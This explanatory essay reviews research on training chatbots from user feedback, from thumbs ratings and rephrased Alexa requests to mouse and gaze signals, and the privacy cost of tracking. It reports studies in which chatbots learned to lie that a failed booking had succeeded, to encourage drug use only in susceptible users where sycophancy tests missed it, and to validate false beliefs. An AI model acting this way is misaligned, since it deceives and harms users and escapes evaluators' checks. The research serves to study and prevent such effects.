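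The critical chatbot was also quite harsh. In the live conversations, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably and had good reason to rate it poorly. They might have given a much higher rating to an answer that gently pointed out the sister's side.

These ratings can be put on roughly the same scale as the comparisons. Judging by the margin of error in the live experiment, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who got the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than the one who got the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. The more agreeable answer won almost exactly as often in the Anthropic and Arena data. The people, topics and answers were too different for a fair test, but the figures give no sign that single ratings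 reward flattery more than comparisons do.

### Thumbs ratings of harmful conversations

Cheng and colleagues asked every participant for a rating, whereas *Who's in Charge?* covers a sample of more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users chose to rate. The study used an AI classifier to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Among those that could give users false beliefs, the most common problem was Claude validating a belief the user already held, such as that their neighbours were spying on them.

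All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar within each subject area, so it wasn't simply a result of people rating personal chats more generously than, say, coding help.

When the harm had apparently already happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote for them, gave far fewer. Many of the second group had said in the conversation that they regretted it. So a thumbs rating can reflect harm if the user has noticed it by the time they rate, but people with new false beliefs usually haven't.

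The researchers say they don't know how users would have rated a different answer, but they did test one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the model to pick the best. The selected answers were harmful about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been.

Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to supporting the claim, because developers typically train such models on comparisons, and this model was more neutral than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But Anthropic had also trained it to value honesty and harmlessness, and the prompts were artificial, so the difference may have nothing to do with how many answers people saw.

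### Learning whom to flatter

When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, it learned to say goodbye too often to everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that an assistant can also learn to treat some users differently from others. The researchers had a small Llama model talk with simulated users, trained it on their thumbs ratings, and repeated this cycle several times. The training method needs only single answers marked good or bad.

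In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and to give everyone else sensible advice.

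The model could respond differently to susceptible users because its prompt included background about the user. Training rewards the best response to each kind of user, and that response was different for susceptible users. The effect would be hard to see in an A/B test. If the share of thumbs-up among 2% of users rises from 50% to 90%, the overall figure rises by only 0.8 points, which looks like an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy didn't detect the change either.

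Williams and colleagues found no dependable fix. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another AI model worked better in some settings. In the booking example, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

Williams and colleagues argue that users' ratings are easier to exploit than annotators' because the assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answers, while a user reveals a good deal in the conversation. This difference would remain if users compared two answers, since the assistant could tailor both to the user.

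Whether a second answer would help depends on the setting, as in the bleach and party examples. A traveller who reads "your flight is booked" next to "the booking failed" will at least check. Someone looking for permission to take drugs may choose the answer that gives it. We can't tell from the simulation how real users would react, because the researchers told the simulated users how to react. The simulation shows the effect of training on such ratings if some people give them, and Cheng's experiments and the Claude data suggest that some do.

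### Testing the number of answers alone

These studies show that people reward flattery both when they compare answers and when they rate a single one, so showing a second answer wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy. The studies don't establish whether a second answer would reduce sycophancy, because the comparisons and the single ratings came from different people with different questions, and the people who compared answers often hadn't asked the questions themselves.

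A direct test would recruit people who each have a real question. Researchers would prepare two answers of about the same length to each question, one flattering and one tactful but frank. They would show half the participants one of the two answers at random, with thumbs buttons. They would show the other half both answers in random order and ask them to choose one. Some questions should involve facts that a reader can check, and others should be mostly about feelings.

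The Bradley–Terry formula makes it possible to compare ratings of single answers with choices between two. Suppose 80% of people give the flattering answer a thumbs-up and 70% give one to the frank answer. The gap in log-odds is about 0.54, which implies that 63% should choose the flattering answer when they see both. If only 55% do, seeing the second answer has made people less receptive to flattery, whereas 70% would mean it has made them more receptive. Detecting a drop from 63% to 55% would take about 1,800 people in each format, about one and a half times as many in total as Cheng and colleagues had.

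Some people rate more strictly than others, which would somewhat shrink the gap between the single ratings. To account for this, a third group could read both answers and give each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This would also separate the effect of seeing an alternative from the effect of having to choose. The same experiment could test Shapira's conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions if some participants in every group judged answers to a stranger's question.

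## What users say after a single answer

Voice assistants gave single answers long before chatbots did, because listening to ten options would take too much time. Someone who asks Amazon's Alexa for a song gets one song or an error message. They can't pick a different result, but they can ask again, and Amazon found a way to learn from these second attempts.

### Rephrased requests to Alexa

Suppose someone asks for the band Imagine Dragons, and Alexa hears "play maj and dragons". It replies that it can't find the artist. As Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, point out, some people then repeat the request more clearly, some ask for something else, such as pop music, and some give up. One person's next request could mean anything, but Amazon had three months of logs from millions of customers. It learns from them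 as follows:

1. Amazon divides the logs into sessions, in which no more than 45 seconds pass between one request and the next.
2. It marks a session as a failure if the user cut Alexa off, for example by saying "stop", or left after Alexa failed to carry out the request. Every other session counts as a success.
3. For each request, it calculates how often people moved on to each other request, and how often the session ended there in success.
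4. It then looks for the replacement with the highest value of

chance of getting from the original request to the new one × chance that the new one succeeds

Suppose that of 100 people whom Alexa misheard, 40 next ask for Imagine Dragons, and 95% of those requests succeed. Another 20 ask for pop music, and 90% of those succeed. Multiplying each request's share of people by its success rate gives Imagine Dragons a score of 0.38 and pop music 0.18, while the original request scores 0. The next time Alexa hears "play maj and dragons", it plays Imagine Dragons without asking the user to confirm, because the question would be one more annoyance. If the original request already scores highest, Alexa doesn't change it.

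In an A/B test lasting over two weeks, the rewrites cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the release, nearly 12 rewrites significantly improved results for every one that significantly worsened them. Some rewrites corrected the user's mistakes instead of Alexa's, such as a missing digit in a radio station's frequency.

Some of the bad rewrites came from people who had changed their minds. Alexa learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for *Carter Four*, probably because the fifth album was hard to get for a while and people settled for the fourth. In the logs, settling for another album looks the same as correcting a mistake. Amazon removes rewrites that lead to more failures than the original request, but it detects failures with a model that uses only what the user and Alexa said. If Alexa plays the wrong song and nobody objects,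 the request may well count as a success.

Rewriting also changes the data that Amazon collects next. Once Alexa plays Imagine Dragons automatically, people stop rephrasing and react to the rewrite instead of the original request. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) found that ignoring this leads to more errors over time. A version that took it into account reduced failures by up to 31%.

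Amazon's method is essentially a large table, like Google's Navboost, and it works because huge numbers of people make the same short requests. Few people type the same three paragraphs into a chatbot, so its developer has to learn from what the user's reply means.

### Five kinds of reply

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts feedback in users' follow-up messages into five kinds. The table's examples are possible replies to the advice about cold water and detergent.

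| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant, how do I get an old wine stain out?" |
| Correction | "No, it's a wool rug, not a cotton one." |
| Complaint without a correction | "That doesn't work." |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure that's safe for wool?" |
| Praise | "Great, it's gone!" |

Liu and colleagues call all of this implicit feedback. The term fits the first four, since the user is usually trying to get a better answer. Praise rarely gets the user anything, so it is closer to explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up.

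Researchers labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations from two public collections. One comes from Chatbot Arena, where people try out models, and the other is WildChat, the logs of a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In the Arena conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

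These proportions don't apply to chatbot users in general. The Arena conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had found to contain feedback. More importantly, users who are still typing after four answers probably haven't got what they wanted, while those who were satisfied or gave up have already left.

A developer with millions of conversations needs a model to label feedback. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it labelled as feedback contained none. People were more consistent when two of the researchers separately sorted messages into praise, negative feedback and neither. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.74.

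### Praise for the wrong answers

Training a model to repeat the answers that users praised may be unsafe, because users often praised the model for going along with an improper request instead of refusing it. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each collection and found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic.

The prompts behind praised answers in the Arena collection were also vaguer and less demanding than average. Many came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it to ignore its safety rules), who used praise to encourage it to go further. A model trained on such praise would learn to give in sooner. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly better than average, perhaps because people there had real tasks and were pleased when the model managed a hard one.

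Complaints seem more trustworthy. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so the complaints probably didn't come mainly from users whom the model had refused.

### The dispute over corrections

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement, one based only on the original request and one based also on the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one kind or the other, and tested them on MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is better on both.

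| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Arena | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, Arena | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench's questions already specify what the user wants, and training on complaints taught the models to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose someone asks how to remove wine from a rug and then adds that the stain is a week old. The revised answer will address old stains, but the model learns to give it in response to the original question, which didn't mention the stain's age.

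Developers also can't assume that a chatbot's answer improves after a complaint. A reward model that took the complaint into account scored the second answer higher than the first only 58% of the time in the Arena conversations and 74% in WildChat.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who had devised the five categories in earlier work, replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to detect its value. They collected 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without seeing the feedback. An AI checker then decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Seeing the feedback raised the share of complaints dealt with from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

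They then gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original question and both revisions, but not the feedback, and asked which revision was better. When only the revision informed by feedback had fixed the issue, Gemini chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour a more polished style over corrected content.

These figures may be unreliable. The checker saw the user's feedback, so it was in effect testing whether a revision did what the user asked, which is much easier for a model that has read the request. When people checked a sample of its decisions on the real conversations, their agreement with it was low (kappa = 0.24). Some of the "fixed" answers may therefore not have been fixed, and the judge may have been right to prefer the others.

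Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They had a model insert errors into good answers to maths, coding and logic questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and write the complaints a user might make. The checker was much more reliable in this experiment, with a kappa of 0.81. The judge still chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, compared with 81% when the smaller model had. This suggests that AI judges miss real faults, but the 34% figure probably exaggerates how often.

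The inserted errors also made it possible to measure how much the wording of a complaint matters.

| What the user's reply contained | Extra errors fixed, larger model | Extra errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 points | 32 points |
| What the error was | 6 points | 17 points |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3 points | 10 points |

The last row is close to what a thumbs-down conveys. By this measure, a full correction is about three times as useful as that, but a model wrote these corrections, and real users may be less clear.

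The judge's mistakes matter because developers now use AI models to do much of the comparison work that annotators used to do. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the original error without feedback, but 72% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it. So users' corrections are most valuable for the errors that an AI judge is more likely to miss.

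This doesn't overturn the results on WildBench, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers without training them. A correction can improve the answer for the person who made it, even if training on it makes answers to other people worse. But GPT-4 graded both of Liu's tests, so some of the drop on WildBench could come from GPT-4 undervaluing the corrections.

### Training on the next message

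Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a way to train on users' replies without labelling them or writing replacement answers. It relies on a model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read it. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a user, and the user replies.
2. The researchers record the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.
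3. They add the user's reply to the original prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and calculate the probability that the model now gives to each token of the same answer.
4. They train the model, without the reply in view, to make tokens more probable if the reply raised their probability and less probable if the reply lowered it.

The size of the adjustment for each token depends on

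A = log(probability with the reply in view / probability without it)

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." They show which tokens the user's reply makes less probable but give no figures, so the probabilities in this table are invented.

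| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, which the model wrote when it should have stopped. The probabilities of the later words hardly change, because after "YES, water is", the next word is almost certain to be "wet" whatever the user wanted. Making the comma less probable makes the alternatives, including stopping, more probable. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

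If the user's next message has nothing to do with the answer, it has little effect on what the model learns. When a user got a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities of the words in the email barely changed, so the model learned almost nothing. Developers can therefore use ordinary conversations without first finding the ones that contain feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, then repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random.

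| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the model is trained on the selected conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying them. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. A company that trained on users' replies to its own assistant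 might do better.

AI judges, which have the weaknesses that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, graded the answers in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. IFEval is less vulnerable to these weaknesses because a program can check whether an answer followed the instructions.

The method also has no safeguard against users who are wrong. If a user insists that bleach is fine for wool, and this shifts the model's output towards agreeing, training will make the model more likely to recommend bleach to users who never mentioned it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour this way, and that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

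### One person's taste

A correction that suits the user who makes it may not suit most other users. One user in Don-Yehiya's data asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe and 50 of them are vegan. Twenty vegans ask for a vegan version, five other people complain the sauce is too thin, and the rest say nothing. Then 80% of the corrections are requests for vegan food, although 95% of the people aren't vegan. A developer who trained the assistant on all the corrections would make the recipe worse for most of the people who ask for it.

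Before their experiment on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out feedback that wasn't relevant to other people asking the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reply into parts. If a user writes "bleach ruins wool, use bullet points, and write me a poem about rugs", the first part is a correction that any good answer needs, the second is an optional preference and the third is a new request. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were needed corrections, 43% were optional preferences and 38% were of no use for improving the answer. The researchers changed the model's default behaviour only in response to the corrections, and trained a separate component to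 decide when an optional preference applied.

On a test with simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening's method, which uses the whole reply, reached 49.6. The advantage may be smaller with real users. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% of those with real users.

That is also a reason to be cautious about adapting an assistant to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on the replies of a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 replies, the model's answers suited this user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. But the simulated user always commented on style, whereas a real person may just ask the next question. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate lasting tastes from passing requests by averaging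 the changes a person asks for over many conversations. Someone who asks for a shorter answer once may be in a hurry, but someone who asks every time probably likes short answers. This method was also tested on simulated users, 40 in all.

### What the user can't see

All these methods depend on people who stay to reply, so abandonment is as much a problem for them as for search engines. Typed reactions can still outnumber ratings, as they did among Google's software developers, but users who wrote nothing may have had different problems from those who replied.

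Even people who reply may not know whether the assistant succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small models that handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers. Each night, the models trained on conversations that seemed successful from the customers' closing words. About 80% of those conversations had failed. In one, a customer asked the model to cancel all their flights. The model didn't finish the task, but the customer couldn't see the booking system, so they thanked it and left.

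After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on a test of airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. When Kongsilp instead trained it on conversations whose outcomes a program had checked, its success rate rose from 28% to 35%. These are averages of three runs with a 20-task test, and even the model trained on checked outcomes got worse at some other tasks. But the fall on airline tasks is too large to be explained by the small size of the test.

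Customers' politeness was misleading even when they knew the outcome. In an experiment with a simulated online shop, some customers thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. An AI reader classified this as approval, and three of five models stopped making purchases almost entirely after training on one to three such conversations on the first night. A stricter reader that ignored anything short of a clear verdict made far fewer mistakes, but it also discarded most of the successes. Kongsilp suggests also learning from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, since a customer who thanks an agent for the wrong item will probably still return it.

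## Mouse and eye movements with one answer and with two

People who read an answer without typing anything still scroll, move the mouse and look at some parts longer than others. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, by Haw-Shiuan Chang and colleagues, tests how well these movements predict which answers people prefer. The researchers recorded the movements when the screen showed one answer and when it showed two.

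### The experiment

The data come from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles selected to be familiar to most people but not well understood. For each topic, a worker spent at least 90 seconds asking a chatbot at least three questions. Software used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking, and the website logged their gaze and mouse position about ten times a second.

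The website assigned each topic to one of two layouts. In one, two randomly chosen models answered side by side, and the worker chose the answer they preferred. In the other, a single model answered, and the worker said whether they preferred its new answer to its previous one. The previous answer was to a different question, so a worker might prefer the new one just because they had asked something more interesting. In both layouts, workers had to state their preference before asking the next question. The paper describes the choice of models as random but not the assignment of topics, so the topics may also have differed between layouts.

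Chang and colleagues summarised the movements as features, such as how far into an answer the worker had read and how long they had spent on it. From these, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's preference. Workers tended to read further into answers they liked. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers, because people had to move it over the text to scroll, but only loosely on short ones.

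### How well behaviour predicts preference

The table shows how often the predictions were right, with standard errors in percentage points. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Two answers (695 cases) | One answer (248 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% ± 3.5 | 52.4% ± 6.7 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% ± 1.3 | 60.1% ± 1.9 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% ± 1.0 | 60.9% ± 3.8 |
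| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% ± 1.0 | 62.9% ± 2.6 |

It was hard to predict from the text which answer users preferred, because all the models wrote competent answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the preferred answer 53% of the time when given only the question and the two answers.

The 63% accuracy with one answer on the screen is well above guessing, so behaviour is still informative in that layout. Behaviour added about 9 points with two answers and 10 or 11 with one, but these figures don't show that the two layouts are equally informative. Judging by the standard errors, the true gain with one answer could be 14 points smaller than with two, or 18 points larger.

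The two settings also involved predicting different things. With one answer, workers preferred the newer answer 70% of the time, and the researchers discarded some of those cases to balance the data. On the full data, always guessing the newer answer would have been right more often than the model was on the balanced data.

The researchers also tried to predict the 1-to-5 score that workers gave a single answer, but their model explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers probably differed in how strictly they scored, and they rarely changed their score within a conversation. Asking them to compare an answer with the previous one avoided this threshold problem, as comparisons generally do, but ordinary assistants don't ask users to do that.

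A developer could still use a trained model on people who give no judgements, since it needs only their movements. But it might be less accurate, because these workers knew they would have to judge every answer and so had a reason to read it. The instructions also encouraged them to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. In addition, the researchers chose the most useful features using all the data, including the test cases, which tends to inflate accuracy. When the model used every feature, its accuracy with two answers was 60.7% instead of 64.2%.

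### Training on predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models. They used only the two-answer data, so the experiment doesn't show what a product that gives single answers could gain. Each model first learned to imitate the answers in the dataset. The researchers then trained it with DPO, treating each predictor's choice as the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 other questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

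| Source of the preferences | Average gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Gaze without mouse | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 0.35 |

Mouse signals nearly tripled the gain, from 0.12 to 0.35, each with a standard error of about 0.05. Oddly, predictions of the workers' choices worked better than the choices themselves. The researchers attribute this to the confidence level attached to each prediction, which let training give more weight to the clear cases, whereas every actual choice counted equally. It is also odd that the most accurate predictor, which used both mouse and gaze, produced a smaller gain than the mouse alone. The researchers suspect that it had learned from noise in the gaze data. Because the results are so uneven, some of the 0.35 gain may be due to chance.

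The human check was small and didn't cover the best result. Pairs of crowdworkers judged one model's answers to 30 questions from before and after it was trained with both mouse and gaze signals. They rated the trained model's answer higher 37% of the time, the starting model's higher 15% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. The crowdworkers agreed only weakly with each other.

The method is also limited in practice because, unlike an ordinary reward model, it needs a record of somebody reading each answer. A developer would therefore have to show new answers to users in every round of training.

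### Long and short reading times

Reading time is as ambiguous in a chat as dwell time is in search. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people answered a chatbot's clarifying questions before getting its response. People who got no questions reviewed the response for an average of 81 seconds (SD 60). Those who got questions spent less time on it, whether or not it contained a mistake. They spent about as long on responses that broke one of the required constraints as on responses that met them all. A developer who took short reading times as a sign of bad answers would have wrongly concluded that the clarifying questions made the answers worse.

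Some developers treat longer reading times as an improvement. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose A/B tests count both the time people spend on a response and the share who scroll to the end. Using both is sensible because someone can reach the end by scrolling quickly. But 100 words of padding would add 25 seconds for anyone who read them at 240 words a minute. Hwang and colleagues warn that changing the page can by itself alter scrolling and reading times, so Microsoft doesn't use its measure of search success when a new version affects the data used to calculate that measure.

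Reading time predicts satisfaction better when it is combined with the content of the answer. In the study of AI overviews by Wang and colleagues at Renmin University and Baidu, a fixed rule based on dwell time had a correlation of 0.29 with users' satisfaction ratings. An AI judge given the query and the overview, but no behaviour data, reached 0.37. Their own model, which combined the behaviour with the text, reached 0.46, but its predictions were still off by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

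### Correcting for answers that people don't copy

Many satisfied users don't copy the answer, especially for some kinds of answer, so copying misses them even though it seems a clearer signal than reading time. *MemoryBench* (2025) builds an extreme version of this into its simulated users. They are four times as likely to copy a long answer as to press "like", and they never copy a short one, but these figures are assumed rather than measured.

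Wang and colleagues try to correct for both problems. They calculate the chance that a user copies an answer by multiplying the chance that the user likes it by the chance that the user acts on liking it. Their method sorts answers into four groups, only one of which is visible in the log. The table shows the method applied to the earlier example, in which users like 50% of factual answers and 80% of conversational replies, and copy 40% of the factual answers they like but only 2% of the conversational replies they like.

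| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 20% | 1.6% |
| Liked, but no reason to copy | 30% | 78.4% |
| Disliked, though the user would have copied a good one | 20% | 0.4% |
| Disliked, and no reason to copy | 30% | 19.6% |

If p is the chance that a user likes an answer and a is the chance that they would act on liking it, then

P(liked, given that it was not copied) = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

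This share is 37.5% for the factual answers and about 80% for the conversational replies. The reward model therefore learns from an uncopied factual answer as 37.5% liked and 62.5% disliked, rather than entirely disliked. Training alternates between estimating these shares and improving the estimates of p and a.

Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated shares are right. Those shares are hard to estimate because the log records only how often people copy, which depends on p times a. Suppose the developer wrongly believes at first that users like 40% of factual answers and copy half of those. Users would then copy 20% of all factual answers, which matches the log. The developer would calculate that an uncopied answer has a 25% chance of being liked, and the overall estimate would stay at 40%. The developer can't correct this mistake from the log alone, and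 would probably need some explicit ratings as well.

The correction worked well in tests on three datasets with known ratings. The researchers simulated which answers users would copy, then measured how much of the variation in the true preferences each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best existing method | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
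| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The correction helped most when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, it beat treating uncopied answers as disliked by about 65 points when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and by about 10 points when they copied 90%.

But in the simulation, as the paper describes it, chance decided which liked answers were copied, so a liked factual answer was no more likely to be copied than a liked joke. The tests therefore didn't reproduce the real-life difference in copying that the method is meant to correct for.

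The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train assistants. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an AI judge rated 93% of one assistant's responses safe with the correction and 84% without it. The simulated users copied only answers labeled less harmful in the dataset. Real people who ask for help with malware would presumably copy the answer that provides it, just as some users praise a chatbot for breaking its rules.

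### What tracking reveals about users

People who press thumbs-up know what they are telling the developer, but they rarely notice when a website records their mouse movements, which can reveal much more. Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021), in *My Mouse, My Rules*, recorded the mouse movements of 1,467 people as they looked at a page of Google results, usually for a few seconds. A simple model could guess age group and gender from the movements alone. Given one person aged 18–35 and one aged 36–66, it would correctly pick the older one 71% of the time. Given a man and a woman, it would correctly tell which was which 65% of the time.

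Leiva and colleagues also built a browser extension that hides these patterns by adding small false movements. The original model then did no better than guessing, but a model retrained on the altered data still ranked ages correctly 61% of the time and genders 63%.

Gaze data is even more sensitive. According to *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021), it may contain information about a person's identity, age, emotional state and physical and mental health. *EyeSpy* (2026) cites work that used eye movements to re-identify people, so removing names from the data may not make it anonymous.

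Some chatbots already send other companies detailed records of their users' visits. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and examined the data the chatbots' websites sent out. Four used Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that reconstructs what a visitor saw and did on a page. Three of these, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent Clarity the prompt and parts of the answer in readable text, along with the user's name and email address. Their privacy policies named some companies that receive data but didn't mention Clarity. The researchers found no readable text sent by the fourth, Microsoft's Copilot.

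Ordinary trackers are even more common. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found an average of 13 per session across 25 chatbot platforms, with over 70% of the traffic going to four companies. Private chats helped a good deal in tests by Jazlan and colleagues, as none sent the conversation or the user's identity to an outside company.

A developer could learn from reading behaviour without keeping every mouse and eye movement. Most of the features in the mouse and gaze experiment are summaries, such as the furthest point a person reached in an answer. The user's browser could calculate these summaries and discard the movements. The summaries would still record how someone read an answer about a pregnancy test, for example.
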